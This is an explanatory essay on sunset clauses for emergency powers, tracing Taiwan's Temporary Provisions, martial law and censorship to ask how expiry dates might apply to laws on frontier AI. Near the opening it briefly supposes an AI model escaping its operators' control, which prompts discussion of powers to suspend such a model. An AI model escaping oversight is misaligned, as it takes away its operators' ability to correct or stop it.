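# Sunset clauses for emergency powers: Taiwan's Temporary Provisions (1948–1991) and laws on frontier AI

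## What are emergency powers and sunset clauses?

An emergency power is authority to act outside normal legal limits or procedures because of a declared or determined danger, such as a war, an epidemic or a terrorist attack. A sunset clause, or expiry date, ends a law, power or order on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislators often attach sunset clauses to emergency powers because, in principle, the extra powers should end when the danger does.

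In 1948 the Republic of China, which has governed Taiwan since 1945, added emergency powers to its constitution to fight a civil war against the Chinese Communist Party. The Temporary Provisions that granted these powers (the full title continues "Effective During the Period of National Mobilization for Suppression of the Communist Rebellion") remained in force until 1991. For most of that time Taiwan was also under martial law, which gave the military authority over civilian life.

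Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which bills usually define by training compute, cost or the developer's revenue. Legislators now discuss powers to stop such a model because it might help someone carry out an attack, or escape its operators' control, faster than a parliament or court could respond. These would also be emergency powers. The question is whether the history of Taiwan and other countries justifies giving them a mandatory expiry date, and what such a clause would need to contain.

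### Why legislators put dates on emergency powers

The United Kingdom has a fairly typical standing emergency power. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations without passing a bill through Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes these regulations as a last resort for the most serious emergencies. By law, whoever makes them must be satisfied that their effect is proportionate to the emergency and that they are compatible with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

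Emergency powers can also rest on a constitution, or have little legal basis. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) compares the legal basis of different countries' responses to COVID-19. Colombia and Madagascar declared states of emergency under their constitutions. The UK, Ireland and Singapore relied on acts of parliament, while Sri Lanka and Somalia took measures without a clear legislative basis. The legal basis affects how hard a power is to remove. A legislature can repeal its own statute by passing another, but removing a power from a constitution usually requires a special majority or a special body. Taiwan's Temporary Provisions had constitutional status, while a power to stop an AI model would more likely be in a statute.

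Emergency statutes tend to pass fast. The UK's Coronavirus Bill became law in about four days in 2020, and the Scottish Parliament took its own coronavirus bill through every stage in one day. Members had only partial information when they voted for measures that restricted movement and assembly and gave the police new tasks. Molloy and colleagues argue that an expiry date partly addresses this problem, because even a sceptical member can accept a doubtful measure if it is temporary. They also repeat a common description of sunset clauses as the "spoonful of sugar" that gets unpalatable laws through parliament. A sunset clause may therefore limit a power that parliament would not have granted without it.

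Sunset clauses are also used outside emergencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes sunset clauses in a single statute from general sunset laws, which cover a whole class of rules. Australia has a general sunset law. Under its Legislation Act 2003, legislative instruments (rules that the executive makes under an act) expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers their expiry. Molloy and colleagues list AI, genetics and bioethics among the fields where legislators have used sunset clauses because the science moves quickly and there is little evidence about which rule is best.

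### What happens when nobody acts

Most laws last until a legislature repeals them. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rule, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. Passing anything takes time, votes and usually the agreement of two chambers, so doing nothing is easiest and the default rule decides many outcomes.

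The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made certain statements critical of the government a crime, is an example. As Prospect magazine recounted, the Act had a sunset clause and expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, so its opponents did not have to assemble a majority for repeal.

Members of the First US Congress debated whether a law taxing imports should carry an expiry date. Some thought the date unnecessary, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal. His reply still seems to be the best short case for sunset clauses. Whoever can block a bill can keep an open-ended power in force by blocking its repeal, but can end a power that has a sunset clause by blocking its renewal. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, applied the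 same reasoning to modern security powers. With a sunset clause, the president has to justify keeping the power, and a simple majority in Congress is enough to let it lapse. Without one, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to repeal the power over a likely veto.

Alexander Hamilton saw a further benefit in the US Constitution's rule that army funding can last only two years at a time. Legislators would have to debate the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, and the opposition could use the debate to warn the public. Gersen was not convinced that time limits must lead to closer scrutiny. Temporary laws may be easier to enact than permanent ones, and legislators may look at them less closely when they come up for renewal.

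A review clause can look much like a sunset clause, but it has the opposite default. It requires a decision by a set date and lets the power continue if no decision is made. (Molloy and colleagues use "review clause" more loosely, for any provision that triggers an assessment of how a law is working.) An open-ended grant sets no date, so the power also continues if no one acts.

Some laws contain both kinds of clause. PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses* describes how the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its provisions to expire after two years, a period the government could extend by six months. The Act also required Parliament to review it every six months, but the powers would have continued if Parliament had missed a review. The powers in Ireland's main emergency health act of the same year were to end after 9 November 2020 unless both houses of parliament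 voted to continue them.

An emergency power can also continue in substance after it formally ends, through a replacement law, which is an ordinary, permanent law that takes over the power's content. Shortly before Taiwan's government lifted martial law in 1987, the parliament passed a national security law. According to The Press' *Martial law may end* (1987), all 12 opposition members staged a sit-in on the assembly floor and called the new law martial rule in another guise. A sunset clause on the original power would not have applied to the new law, whether or not they were right about it.

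### An order, a declaration and a power

People who say an emergency power has expired may mean that a single order ran out, that a declared state of emergency ended, or that the law granting the power lapsed. An expiry date on an order does not limit how long the declaration or the law behind it lasts.

A hypothetical country has a permanent law that lets a minister declare an AI emergency and, while the declaration stands, order a company to suspend a model for up to 30 days. On 1 March the minister declares an emergency and orders a company to suspend a model. The order lapses at the end of 30 March, but the declaration and the law are still in force, so the minister signs an identical order on 31 March and another on 30 April. Twelve such orders keep the model suspended for 360 days, even though each expires on time. Neither the declaration nor any of the orders needs approval from outside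 the ministry.

Suppose parliament now adds an expiry date to the declaration, so that it lapses after 90 days unless parliament extends it. The minister can issue three full orders and then has to ask parliament for an extension. But if the law lets the minister declare a new emergency on day 91, the 90 days start again and the expiry date achieves very little. An expiry date on the law itself, say after five years, would stop all new declarations and orders until parliament passed the law again. It would not stop the minister from issuing one order after another for a year within those five years.

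The British rules come close to the first version of this example. Under section 26 of the Civil Contingencies Act (*Part 2 Emergency powers*), emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at the latest. The government can then make new ones, and the lapse does not undo anything officials did under the old ones. The Act itself has no expiry date. The Cabinet Office is preparing a review of it for 2027, but the Act will remain in force whether or not the review leads to changes.

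A temporary law may continue to have effects after it expires. *After the sunset* (2013), an article in the European Journal of Law and Economics, criticised earlier scholarship for assuming that a law's effects stop when it expires.

Taiwan's Temporary Provisions treated the declared emergency and the emergency powers separately, so ending both took decisions by two institutions. In the version that Taiwan's Presidential Office published as *動員戡亂時期臨時條款* (1966), the president was to declare the end of the period of mobilization against the rebellion, while the National Assembly, the body that amended the constitution, was to decide whether to change or repeal the Provisions.

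### Taiwan's history and institutions in outline

Japan ruled Taiwan until 1945, when the Republic of China took control of the island. The Republic's ruling party was the Kuomintang (KMT), or Chinese Nationalist Party, under Chiang Kai-shek. On the mainland the KMT was fighting the Communists, and the Republic's new constitution took effect on 25 December 1947, in the middle of that war. Under it the National Assembly elected the president and amended the constitution, and the Legislative Yuan made ordinary laws. ("Yuan" is the Chinese term for a branch of government; the Executive Yuan is the cabinet.)

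After losing the mainland in 1949, the KMT government fled to Taiwan with about two million supporters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight*. It still claimed to be the government of all China, and it ruled the island as a one-party state. Martial law barred new parties and let military courts try civilians. The Garrison Command, a military body, enforced martial law and ran much of the censorship.

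Members of the National Assembly and the Legislative Yuan elected in mainland China in the 1940s kept their seats for decades, on the ground that new elections could not be held there. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990), a binding ruling by Taiwan's constitutional judges, the Grand Justices, required those who had never faced re-election to leave by the end of 1991.

By then the country was democratizing. Dissidents had founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986, despite the ban. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, lifted martial law in July 1987, and the next president, Lee Teng-hui, announced the end of the Temporary Provisions in 1991. Voters chose a new National Assembly that December, and a 1994 constitutional amendment let them elect the president directly.

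### Two instruments with two end dates

The Temporary Provisions were separate from martial law, but popular summaries often merge the two. Chen Cheng, who headed both the provincial government and the Garrison Command, ordered martial law in Taiwan in May 1949. The order closed all but three ports, set curfews and prohibited strikes and public gatherings, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016). A Taipei Times news report (2020) said instead that the National Assembly imposed martial law, and the newspaper's history column *April 26 to May 2* (2021) called the Provisions the basis for it.

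| | Temporary Provisions | Martial law decree |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Addition to the constitution | Order covering Taiwan Province |
| Issued by | National Assembly | Provincial government and Garrison Command |
| Legal basis | Procedure for amending the constitution | Article 3 of the Martial Law Act |
| In force from | 10 May 1948 | 20 May 1949 |
| Ended | 1 May 1991 | 15 July 1987 |

In a 2010 inquiry, the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, examined the decree's legal basis. Article 3 of the Martial Law Act allowed a local commander to declare provisional martial law in a sudden attack or other extraordinary event, but required the commander to report it up the chain of command so that the Legislative Yuan could ratify it. The Control Yuan could not establish whether anyone ever submitted Chen's decree.

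The confusion is understandable, because from 1950 martial law in Taiwan arguably rested at least partly on the Temporary Provisions. Chiang Kai-shek's nationwide martial law order of December 1948 cited the Provisions but excluded Taiwan. In November 1949 the Executive Yuan resolved to bring Taiwan into the nationwide zone, and the Legislative Yuan ratified this in March 1950. The Control Yuan thought the ratification could be read as also covering Chen's decree, but it found no presidential proclamation of the extension and doubted that the extension was formally valid without one.

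The end dates are much less open to argument. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 272* (1991) dates martial law in Taiwan from 20 May 1949 to its abolition on 15 July 1987. Lifting martial law did not repeal the Temporary Provisions or end the declared period of rebellion. Both lasted until 1991. The National Assembly voted on 22 April to repeal the Provisions, as the government's *History of Constitutional Revisions in the Republic of China* records, and on 30 April Lee announced that the period of rebellion would end on 1 May.

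## When were the Temporary Provisions supposed to end?

The Temporary Provisions never had an expiry date. Encyclopedias often say they should have lapsed after three years, but the 1948 text only required the president to convene the National Assembly by 25 December 1950 to decide whether to extend or abolish them. The text did not specify what would happen if the Assembly failed to meet. The requirement was therefore a review clause, and the powers continued when the date passed without a decision.

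The mistake is easy to make because the review date fell exactly three years after the constitution took effect, and English sources can add to the confusion. Taiwan Documents Project's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948) bears the original date but reproduces the text as last amended in 1972, which no longer included the review date. The government's *History of Constitutional Revisions in the Republic of China* lists under 1948 several powers that the Assembly did not add until 1960 and 1966.

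### The text of 1948

*1948年《動員戡亂時期臨時條款》的醞釀與制定* (Wang 2025) reproduces the earlier drafts beside the Chinese text that the Assembly adopted on 18 April 1948. The adopted text has an opening sentence and four short paragraphs.

The opening sentence of the Provisions cites Article 174 of the constitution, the procedure for constitutional amendments. One-fifth of all delegates had to propose a change, two-thirds had to be present, and three-quarters of those present had to agree. Lawyers later disagreed about whether this made the Provisions part of the constitution. Foreign Minister Wang Shih-chieh, who drafted the final version, told the Assembly that it was voting on an amendment. The law professor Hu argued in *Cabinet Rule in the Republic of China* in 1990 that the Assembly had "enacted" the Provisions and not "amended" the constitution, so they could not rank as supreme law. In practice,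 the Assembly kept using Article 174 to change the Provisions, and repealing them required meeting the same thresholds.

The next part grants the power. During the period of mobilization, the president could take emergency measures by resolution of the cabinet, either to avert an imminent danger to the state or the people or to deal with a serious financial or economic crisis. In doing so the president did not have to follow the procedures in Articles 39 and 43 of the constitution, both of which gave the Legislative Yuan a say:

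- Article 39 let the president declare martial law, but the Legislative Yuan had to approve or later confirm the declaration, and it could ask the president to lift it.
- Article 43 let the president issue emergency orders only while the Legislative Yuan was in recess, and only for natural disasters, epidemics or grave financial or economic events. The president had to submit each order to the legislators within a month. If they refused consent, it lapsed at once.

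The Provisions weakened the Legislative Yuan's check on emergency measures. It could change or abolish a measure under Article 57, the ordinary procedure for objecting to a major cabinet policy. The cabinet could, with the president's approval, send the objection back, and the legislators then needed a two-thirds vote of those present to insist on it. A president and premier who agreed could therefore keep a measure in force with the support of little more than a third of the legislators present, whereas under Article 43 they would have needed a majority. Measures also now stayed in force by default until the legislators acted against them.

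In May 1948, the jurist Lou Pang-yen pointed out that Germany's Weimar constitution had also given its president emergency powers that parliament could cancel. He thought the same safeguard in China would probably not matter much in practice.

Under the third paragraph of the Provisions, the president was to declare the period of mobilization over, or the Legislative Yuan could ask the president to do so. The wording leaves unclear whether the president had to comply. The period had begun with a government order of July 1947 and had no time limit.

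The Provisions end with a review clause, which required the president to convene an extraordinary session of the Assembly by 25 December 1950 to discuss amendments to the constitution. If the period of mobilization was not over by then, the session was to decide whether to extend or abolish the Provisions (應否延長或廢止). The Grand Justices repeated the deadline for convening the Assembly in J.Y. Interpretation No. 314 (1993).

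### How the review date got into the text

Chiang Kai-shek's advisers started looking for a way around the constitution less than a month after it took effect. One of them, Chen Li-fu, reported in January 1948 that Article 43 applied only during a legislative recess and that its list of dangers might not cover a civil war. In late March another adviser, the jurist Wang Chung-hui, drafted a set of temporary provisions that made the president fully responsible for removing obstacles to constitutional government. Chiang edited the draft so that he could issue orders without following legal procedures, and Wang then replaced this wording with a vaguer phrase about expedient measures.

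The last article of that draft would have repealed the provisions when the suppression of the rebellion ended. As Wang observed, it was a time-limited law with no end date. The foreign minister's version of 8 April added the cabinet resolution and the Legislative Yuan's check. It also dropped the sentence on repeal, leaving only a rule about who could declare the emergency over.

The date of 25 December 1950 came from a separate dispute. Many KMT delegates wanted to amend the new constitution at once, mostly to give the National Assembly more power. Chiang opposed this, partly because he needed the cooperation of two smaller parties that were against amending it so soon. When the Temporary Provisions came before the Assembly on 15 April, they had 771 co-sponsors, but observers noticed much more applause for a rival proposal to expand the Assembly's own powers. That evening Chiang invited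 the restless delegates to dinner and settled on an extraordinary session by 25 December 1950, a year later than another delegate, Lin Pin, had proposed. He wrote in his diary that all the other amendments could wait until then.

Some delegates still accused Chiang's aide of inventing the offer, and Chiang had to sit in on the committee himself before it agreed on 17 April to write the promised session into the text. The Assembly passed the Provisions on 18 April and elected Chiang president on 19 April.

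The date was thus a concession to delegates who wanted more power, and the Provisions' future was to be decided at a meeting called for another purpose. That may be why nobody drafted a consequence for missing the date.

### What followed when no session met

On what seems the better reading, missing the date of 25 December 1950 breached a duty but did not end the emergency powers. The text granted them for the whole period of mobilization, which ended only when the president declared it over. The word "extended" could support the opposite reading, that the powers lapsed on that date, since only something with a fixed term needs extending. But the same sentence also contains "abolished", and a law that ends by itself doesn't need to be abolished.

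The duty to convene the Assembly also belonged to the president, and delegates could not convene it without him. Under Article 30 of the constitution, which the Legislative Yuan quoted in its request for J.Y. Interpretation No. 29, two-fifths of the delegates could request an extraordinary session, but the president had to call it.

By December 1950 the government had lost the mainland, and many delegates were still there. *The Constitutional Way To Victory* (1966), a pro-government account in the magazine Taiwan Review, gives this as the reason the extraordinary session could not meet. This is a fair explanation for 1950, but the obstacle could be overcome. The Assembly met in Taipei in early 1954, when it had to elect a president, with 1,578 delegates for 3,045 seats. A few weeks earlier, Taiwan's Presidential Office had published an amendment that set the quorum for opening a meeting at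 one-third.

On 11 March 1954 the Assembly decided that the Provisions should remain in force until annulled. Taiwan Review explained that the decision was necessary because only 1,463 delegates were present, too few for the two-thirds quorum that a constitutional amendment required. Without that quorum, the Assembly could not repeal the Provisions either, so they stayed in force. If the Provisions had contained a sunset clause that required the same quorum for renewal, they would have expired because too few delegates were present to renew them.

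The 1948 text called for an extraordinary session, but the Assembly of 1954 was meeting in regular session. Ten weeks earlier, the Grand Justices had ruled in Interpretation No. 29 that a regular session could use the powers of an extraordinary one. The ruling did not mention the Temporary Provisions, but it would have been an answer to any objection that the Assembly was in the wrong kind of session.

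The Provisions had continued for more than three years past their review date without any decision by the Assembly. Few occasions arose to test whether they were still valid, because no president issued an emergency decree under them between July 1949 and August 1959.

### Members who could not be replaced

The quality of a review depends on the body that carries it out. The lack of mainland elections affected the Republic's three elected national bodies: the National Assembly, the Legislative Yuan and the Control Yuan.

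The legislators' three-year terms ended on 7 May 1951. The cabinet proposed extending them by a year, the president put this to the Legislative Yuan, and the legislators agreed. They did the same in 1952 and 1953. Because the legislators were extending their own terms, their vote was not much of an independent check, but each extension had an end date and someone had to ask for the next one.

In January 1954, with another extension due in May and the six-year terms of the Control Yuan's members about to expire in June, the cabinet turned to the Grand Justices. They answered within eight days of the cabinet's decision to ask. J.Y. Interpretation No. 31 held that members of both bodies should continue in office until successors could be lawfully elected and convened. The Grand Justices reasoned that the constitution set up five branches of government, and that letting two of them stop working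 would defeat its purpose. This is a serious argument, since an empty parliament could not have checked the president at all. But the ruling replaced a yearly decision with permission that had no end date. (In 1990 the Grand Justices held, in J.Y. Interpretation No. 261, that No. 31 had never meant members to stay indefinitely.)

National Assembly delegates did not need such a ruling, because Article 28 of the constitution kept them in office past their six-year terms until the next Assembly convened. A new Assembly could not convene without an election, so the delegates who were supposed to review the emergency powers kept their seats for as long as the emergency prevented elections.

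The remaining difficulty was the two-thirds quorum, which the constitution based on the "total" number of delegates without defining that total. By 1960, the definition determined whether the Assembly could amend anything. The Assembly's secretariat described several ways of counting the total in its request for a ruling. Taiwan Review's *The Constitutional Issues And The National Assembly* (1960) put the number of remaining delegates at 1,574.

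| What counts as the total | Delegates | Two-thirds quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Seats fixed by law | 3,045 | 2,030 |
| Delegates actually elected | 2,961 | 1,974 |
| Delegates who registered at the 1948 session | 2,841 | 1,894 |
| Delegates who registered before the 1954 session | 1,643 | 1,096 |
| Delegates remaining in early 1960 | 1,574 | 1,050 |

With 1,574 delegates, the Assembly could not meet the first three quorums and never would, because delegates kept dying and most vacancies had no eligible replacement. It had used the figure 3,045 at both earlier sessions.

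On 12 February 1960, eight days before the third session opened, the Grand Justices chose the most permissive kind of count. J.Y. Interpretation No. 85 defined the total as the delegates who had been lawfully elected and could answer a summons. This excluded delegates stranded on the mainland but included those who could come and stayed away. Taiwan Review's *Problems of Constitutional amendment* (1960) linked the ruling to *rebus sic stantibus*, a legal doctrine under which an obligation may change when the circumstances behind it have changed fundamentally. The Grand Justices thought the constitution's drafters could not have foreseen the loss of the mainland and would not have wanted it to paralyse the Assembly.

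Under the old count, an amendment needed 1,523 votes (three-quarters of 2,030). Under the new one, 788 could be enough, and the number would fall further as delegates died. After the ruling, the explanation that Taiwan Review later gave for the 1954 decision no longer applied. From February 1960 the Assembly could have repealed the Temporary Provisions, but it expanded them instead.

### Four amendments

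Chiang's second term was due to end in May 1960, and Article 47 of the constitution allowed a president only one re-election. Neither Chiang nor his supporters wanted to amend Article 47 itself, because they regarded the constitution as a mandate from the whole Chinese people and therefore as a weapon against the Communists. Shortly before the session, Taiwan Review described the alternative, a temporary provision that would only suspend the article during the emergency. Its full text would come back into force afterwards. The magazine compared this to how the British Parliament postponed general elections during both world wars.

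The comparison is limited because both British postponements ended when the fighting did, while Taiwan's would last until the president, whose own term limit it suspended, declared the emergency over.

The Assembly lifted the limit in March 1960 for as long as the period of mobilization lasted. The same amendment, in the version that Taiwan's Presidential Office published on 11 March, also removed the review date and the Legislative Yuan's right to ask the president to declare the period over. Removing the date changed little in practice, because it had passed more than nine years earlier. Removing the legislators' right left the president alone to declare the emergency over, and no one outside the presidency had a formal way to start that process.

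The delegates also wanted more power for themselves. Under Article 27 of the constitution, the Assembly could propose principles for national laws and put laws to a referendum among its own members only after half of the country's counties and cities had used the same rights. That could not happen after the government lost the mainland. The 1960 amendment provided for a body to study the matter and a special session to discuss it. When that session met in February 1966, the Assembly exempted itself from Article 27 and gave itself a permanent research body on constitutional questions. The president could call further special sessions on such proposals only if he thought it necessary.

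A larger expansion followed within six weeks. On 19 March 1966 the Assembly's regular session adopted, with 1,138 votes, an amendment that gave the president three further powers for the duration of the emergency:

- to set up a body to decide major policy on mobilization and to run the administration of war zones;
- to reorganize the central government's agencies and their staffing;
- to hold elections in the areas under government control, to fill vacant seats in the national bodies and add seats where the population had grown.

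Taiwan Review presented the new body as a counterpart to the US National Security Council and said it would prepare the country for a counterattack on the mainland. It noted that a National Defense Council already existed in the president's office, and Chiang's secretary-general said the amendment gave the council legal status. The magazine also assured readers that the legislature kept control through the budget. But most of the legislators who would vote on that budget had not faced an election for 18 years.

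Hu described the body after it became the National Security Council. The president chaired it, and the premier and relevant ministers sat on it and had to follow his decisions. Under the constitution, the premier led the government and answered to the Legislative Yuan, but the council moved the real decisions to the president, who did not answer to the legislature. Hu called this a double-track system, in which the constitutional offices still existed but a set of extraordinary institutions had taken over much of their power. The description fits the text of the 1966 amendment well, since the president could create the council without the cabinet's agreement or the legislature's approval.

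The election clause was a response to Taiwan having few seats in bodies that were supposed to represent all of China, even though the island's population had more than doubled since 1947, to 13 million. The first supplementary elections took place in 1969. In March 1972, a few months after the Republic of China lost its seat in the United Nations, the Assembly amended the Provisions for the last time and made such elections regular. Added legislators would serve three-year terms, and added members of the National Assembly and the Control Yuan would serve six-year terms. Members from the original elections did not have to stand again until the government recovered the mainland and could hold elections there.

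Some of the candidates who had been next in line for seats in 1948 argued that the 1972 text had lengthened the original terms, so they should be allowed to fill seats as legislators died. The Grand Justices rejected this argument in J.Y. Interpretation No. 150. They held that the original terms had expired on 7 May 1951 and that only people who were legislators on that day could stay on. Those members therefore kept their seats even though their terms had legally ended.

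### Eleven emergency decrees

Presidents seldom used the emergency power itself. Wang counted 11 decrees in the official gazettes between 1948 and 1988.

| Date | President | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 1948 | Chiang Kai-shek | Financial and economic emergency measures |
| 10 December 1948 | Chiang Kai-shek | Martial law nationwide, except in Taiwan and several western regions |
| 18 January 1949 | Chiang Kai-shek | Short-term gold bonds |
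| 25 February 1949 | Li Tsung-jen (acting) | Financial reform |
| 2 July 1949 | Li Tsung-jen (acting) | Silver currency |
| 7 July 1949 | Li Tsung-jen (acting) | More of southern China designated as a combat zone |
| 23 July 1949 | Li Tsung-jen (acting) | Patriotic bonds |
| 31 August 1959 | Chiang Kai-shek | Flood relief and reconstruction |
| 16 December 1978 | Chiang Ching-kuo | Response to the break in US relations |
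| 18 January 1979 | Chiang Ching-kuo | Supplement to the previous decree |
| 13 January 1988 | Lee Teng-hui | Measures after Chiang Ching-kuo's death |

Seven of the 11 decrees date from the last year of the war on the mainland, and five of those dealt with money. The other four were spread over about four decades after the move to Taiwan. Chiang Kai-shek issued only one of these four, after the floods of August 1959, at the request of his premier, Chen Cheng. Article 43 already covered natural disasters, so Chiang was using a power created for a civil war as a quicker way to deal with a flood.

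An expiry date on each decree would have made little difference. The Provisions changed Taiwan's government mainly through clauses added from 1960 on, which let the same president be re-elected without limit and set up his own policymaking bodies. Those clauses were always in force and needed no decree. Wang also dated the real growth of presidential power to the 1960s, and noted that the 1948 version had still required the president to act with the cabinet.

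The decree of 16 December 1978 shows most clearly how the emergency power affected the process of renewal. The United States had just announced that it would recognize the People's Republic of China and end formal relations with Taipei. Chiang Ching-kuo responded by putting the armed forces on alert and suspending all campaigning and the supplementary elections due a week later. Those elections were for the only seats in the national bodies that voters could regularly refill. They were held in December 1980, and the members elected in the 1940s stayed in office throughout.

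## How did martial law control information?

Presidents issued only 11 decrees under the Temporary Provisions, but the military used martial law every day. Officers could ban a magazine, open a letter or put a civilian on trial without asking the president or the Legislative Yuan. Their authority came from a decree that Chen Cheng issued on 19 May 1949, which took effect at midnight and had no end date.

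### A decree of doubtful validity

Some critics say Chen had no right to declare martial law, because Article 39 of the constitution gave that power to the president. According to the Taipei Times, Chen wrote in his memoir that he acted on direct orders from the central government. A local commander could declare provisional martial law, so the weaker point in the declaration's legal basis is probably the Legislative Yuan's ratification, which the Control Yuan could not trace.

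The cabinet had known about this gap since at least April 1959. That month the defence ministry proposed a revised decree for Taiwan, and the cabinet's secretariat warned that publishing it could raise the question of whether the 1949 decree was valid. The secretariat recommended approving the revision but sending it to the Garrison Command as a secret internal guideline, and announcing it only if Taiwan moved to combat readiness. An expiry date would have made this secrecy harder, because the government would have had to renew the decree in public and someone might have asked whether it was valid.

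The Legislative Yuan's vote of March 1950, which arguably covered Taiwan as part of nationwide martial law, was irregular too. It ratified two orders together. The legislature's defence committee noted that the cabinet had taken four months to submit one, longer than the constitution allowed. The committee recommended ratification anyway because the Temporary Provisions set no time limit, and nobody in the chamber objected. The other order, which added Taiwan, needed a presidential proclamation that no one has found. Acting President Li Tsung-jen had left Chongqing the day after the cabinet's resolution and later flew to the United States. The Presidential Office assumed that the proclamation had existed and the government had lost it on the mainland.

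These defects matter most for military trials. In a "combat zone", the Martial Law Act let military courts try civilians for ten groups of crimes, including homicide and counterfeiting. The list for an "alert zone" was shorter, but in the version of the Act that Taiwan's Presidential Office published in January 1949, both lists included offences against state security. A separate notice, not Chen's decree, made Taiwan a combat zone in January 1950, with the cabinet's approval. The Control Yuan reasoned that if the nationwide order was invalid, the military courts' jurisdiction was also defective, and the property they had confiscated might need to be reviewed, but only the Grand Justices could settle the question.

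### The rules and the censors

The censors' main legal basis was Article 11 of the Martial Law Act, which is quoted in a history in the library of the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions. It allowed the commander of an area under martial law to stop meetings and petitions, ban speeches, newspapers, magazines and other publications, and open, withhold or confiscate mail and telegrams. Article 7 placed local officials, judges and prosecutors under the same commander's orders, so on paper, any local judge a publisher asked to overrule the commander was the commander's subordinate.

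Officials based more than 30 regulations on martial law, and the Asia Pacific Forum history traces even school hairstyle rules to them. The regulations on publications, recordings and performances prohibited defaming government leaders, promoting communism, weakening loyalty to the government and disturbing social order. Censors could also act against anything that "confuses public opinion" and harms civilian or military morale, a standard quoted in Newsweek (Mooney, 1987, *A Break With the Past*). Almost any political article could probably fit that description, and the government alone decided which ones did.

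The Taiwan Garrison Command coordinated information control. It took its later form in 1958, when the government merged several military bodies. According to a thesis on its history, *戒嚴時期台灣警備總司令部的籌建、功能與運作(1958-1992)*, the command took direction from the National Security Bureau, drew up plans, obtained the defence ministry's approval and then had police, military police, investigators or soldiers carry them out. Its duties included inspecting mail, monitoring telecommunications, censoring culture, investigating dissidents and running military trials of civilians, so it could read an author's letters, ban the author's article and prosecute the author.

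### What happened to a magazine issue

The opposition magazines of the 1970s and 1980s show in the most detail how censorship worked. Their publishers belonged to the *dangwai* ("outside the party") movement, the loose opposition that existed before anyone dared to found a party.

Censors often began work on a magazine issue before it was printed. Huang reconstructs the process from the intelligence services' own files in *Fighting Like a Guerrilla*. Informers reported what a magazine was going to publish, who had written it and which firms would print it. The Garrison Command's cultural team described its method as digging up the roots, cutting the roots and sweeping up the leaves. The first meant acting at the printers and binders, and the other two meant acting while finished copies were on their way to readers.

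If the censors judged an issue harmful, they had four measures available, which Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat, listed in the Taipei Times (2018):

1. They could remove or black out an article.
2. They could ban the issue, although many shops went on selling banned issues under the counter.
3. They could confiscate the copies.
4. They could suspend the magazine's licence.

Publishers prepared for a suspension by registering several similar titles. According to Mooney, editors called the extra licences "spare tires" and switched to one when they lost another. In April 1983 the authorities imposed a one-year ban on The Eighties, a magazine published by the legislator Kang Ning-hsiang, according to *Freedom of the press* (1983) by the International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan.

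In March 1985 the Garrison Command began raiding magazine offices, often without search warrants, and seized more than 20,000 copies. It also posted hundreds of agents at newsstands and bookshops to identify buyers and intimidate dealers. Editors could be left with no decision to appeal. Antonio Chiang, whose Asian Weekly had been banned for five weeks in a row, told Mooney that he did not know why or even who was responsible.

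The International Committee for Human Rights in Taiwan, a monitoring group in the Netherlands, counted 187 acts of censorship in 1984, up from an average of about 30 a year before that. A Taiwanese anti-censorship group had documented another 207 by the middle of 1985. Officials said there were more critical magazines to act against. The number of titles had indeed grown quickly after 1981, but that does not explain why censors seized such a large share of them. Van der Wees, who edited the Committee's bulletin, put the share at about 95 percent by September 1985. His figure and the 1984 count come from the same circle of campaigners, so it would be better to have the Garrison Command's own totals.

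### Thirty-one newspapers

Daily newspapers needed less policing because the government limited their number, which stayed at 31 from 1952 to 1987, according to a Taipei Times history column (Cheung, 2019). A 1952 ordinance required the government to restrict the number of publications to save resources in wartime, and other rules limited registration and printing. Newspapers also had a page limit, which rose from six pages to eight in 1958, ten in 1967 and twelve in 1974. The KMT, the government or the military owned 15 of the 31 papers.

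The justification for the cap changed over time. By the 1980s Taiwan was a rich exporter and could hardly claim a shortage of paper. James Soong, a former head of the Government Information Office, said the cap kept the industry healthy during a period of emergency, because newspapers fighting to survive might print harmful content. He also denied that there was a ban, citing the 31 newspapers that sold at least 3.5 million copies a day. Cheng She-wo, a veteran publisher, replied that the existing newspapers had no need to work hard, and that the courts could deal with anyone who broke the law.

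In January 1987 a magazine survey found that 63 percent of respondents did not know about the newspaper ban. When the government lifted martial law that July, its spokesman defended the emergency measures by saying that their effect had been "minimal" and that some citizens still did not know they existed (Taiwan Review, *Emergency Decree Lifted*, 1987). But people learn about press restrictions mostly from the press, so successful censorship would also leave them unaware.

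The government accepted new newspapers from 1 January 1988, and by the end of that year there were 126.

### Books, songs and television

Censors judged books by their authors and translators as much as by their contents. In 1954 the Cultural Purity Movement set out to remove "red" (leftist), "yellow" (sexual) and "black" (revealing government secrets) material. The authorities also banned dictionaries and car manuals because their writers had stayed in China after the civil war. Examples appeared in an exhibition reviewed by the Taipei Times (2025). The authorities targeted Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* because its translator was a leftist.

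These bans also created a market, because readers and students still needed the books. Tsai's *The Publishing of Unauthorized Edition During the Martial Law Period (1949-1987)* describes how publishers reissued them in disguise and sometimes changed or cut the text. A reader could therefore have a banned book without knowing who had written it or what was missing.

Song censorship spread in a similar way. The government's first list contained 122 songs, most of them Mandarin pop songs from Shanghai that it considered indecent. Later lists added many more songs in Taiwanese and Japanese, according to Sound Traces' *Song Censorship Decree Issued*.

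Television was easier to supervise than print because there were only three stations, and producers had to submit films and programmes to the Government Information Office for review. The Broadcasting and Television Act of January 1976, as Taiwan's Presidential Office published it, put all radio and television under the Government Information Office and made the frequencies state property. Its opening article lists the purposes of broadcasting and puts explaining national policy and publicizing government orders before reporting the news.

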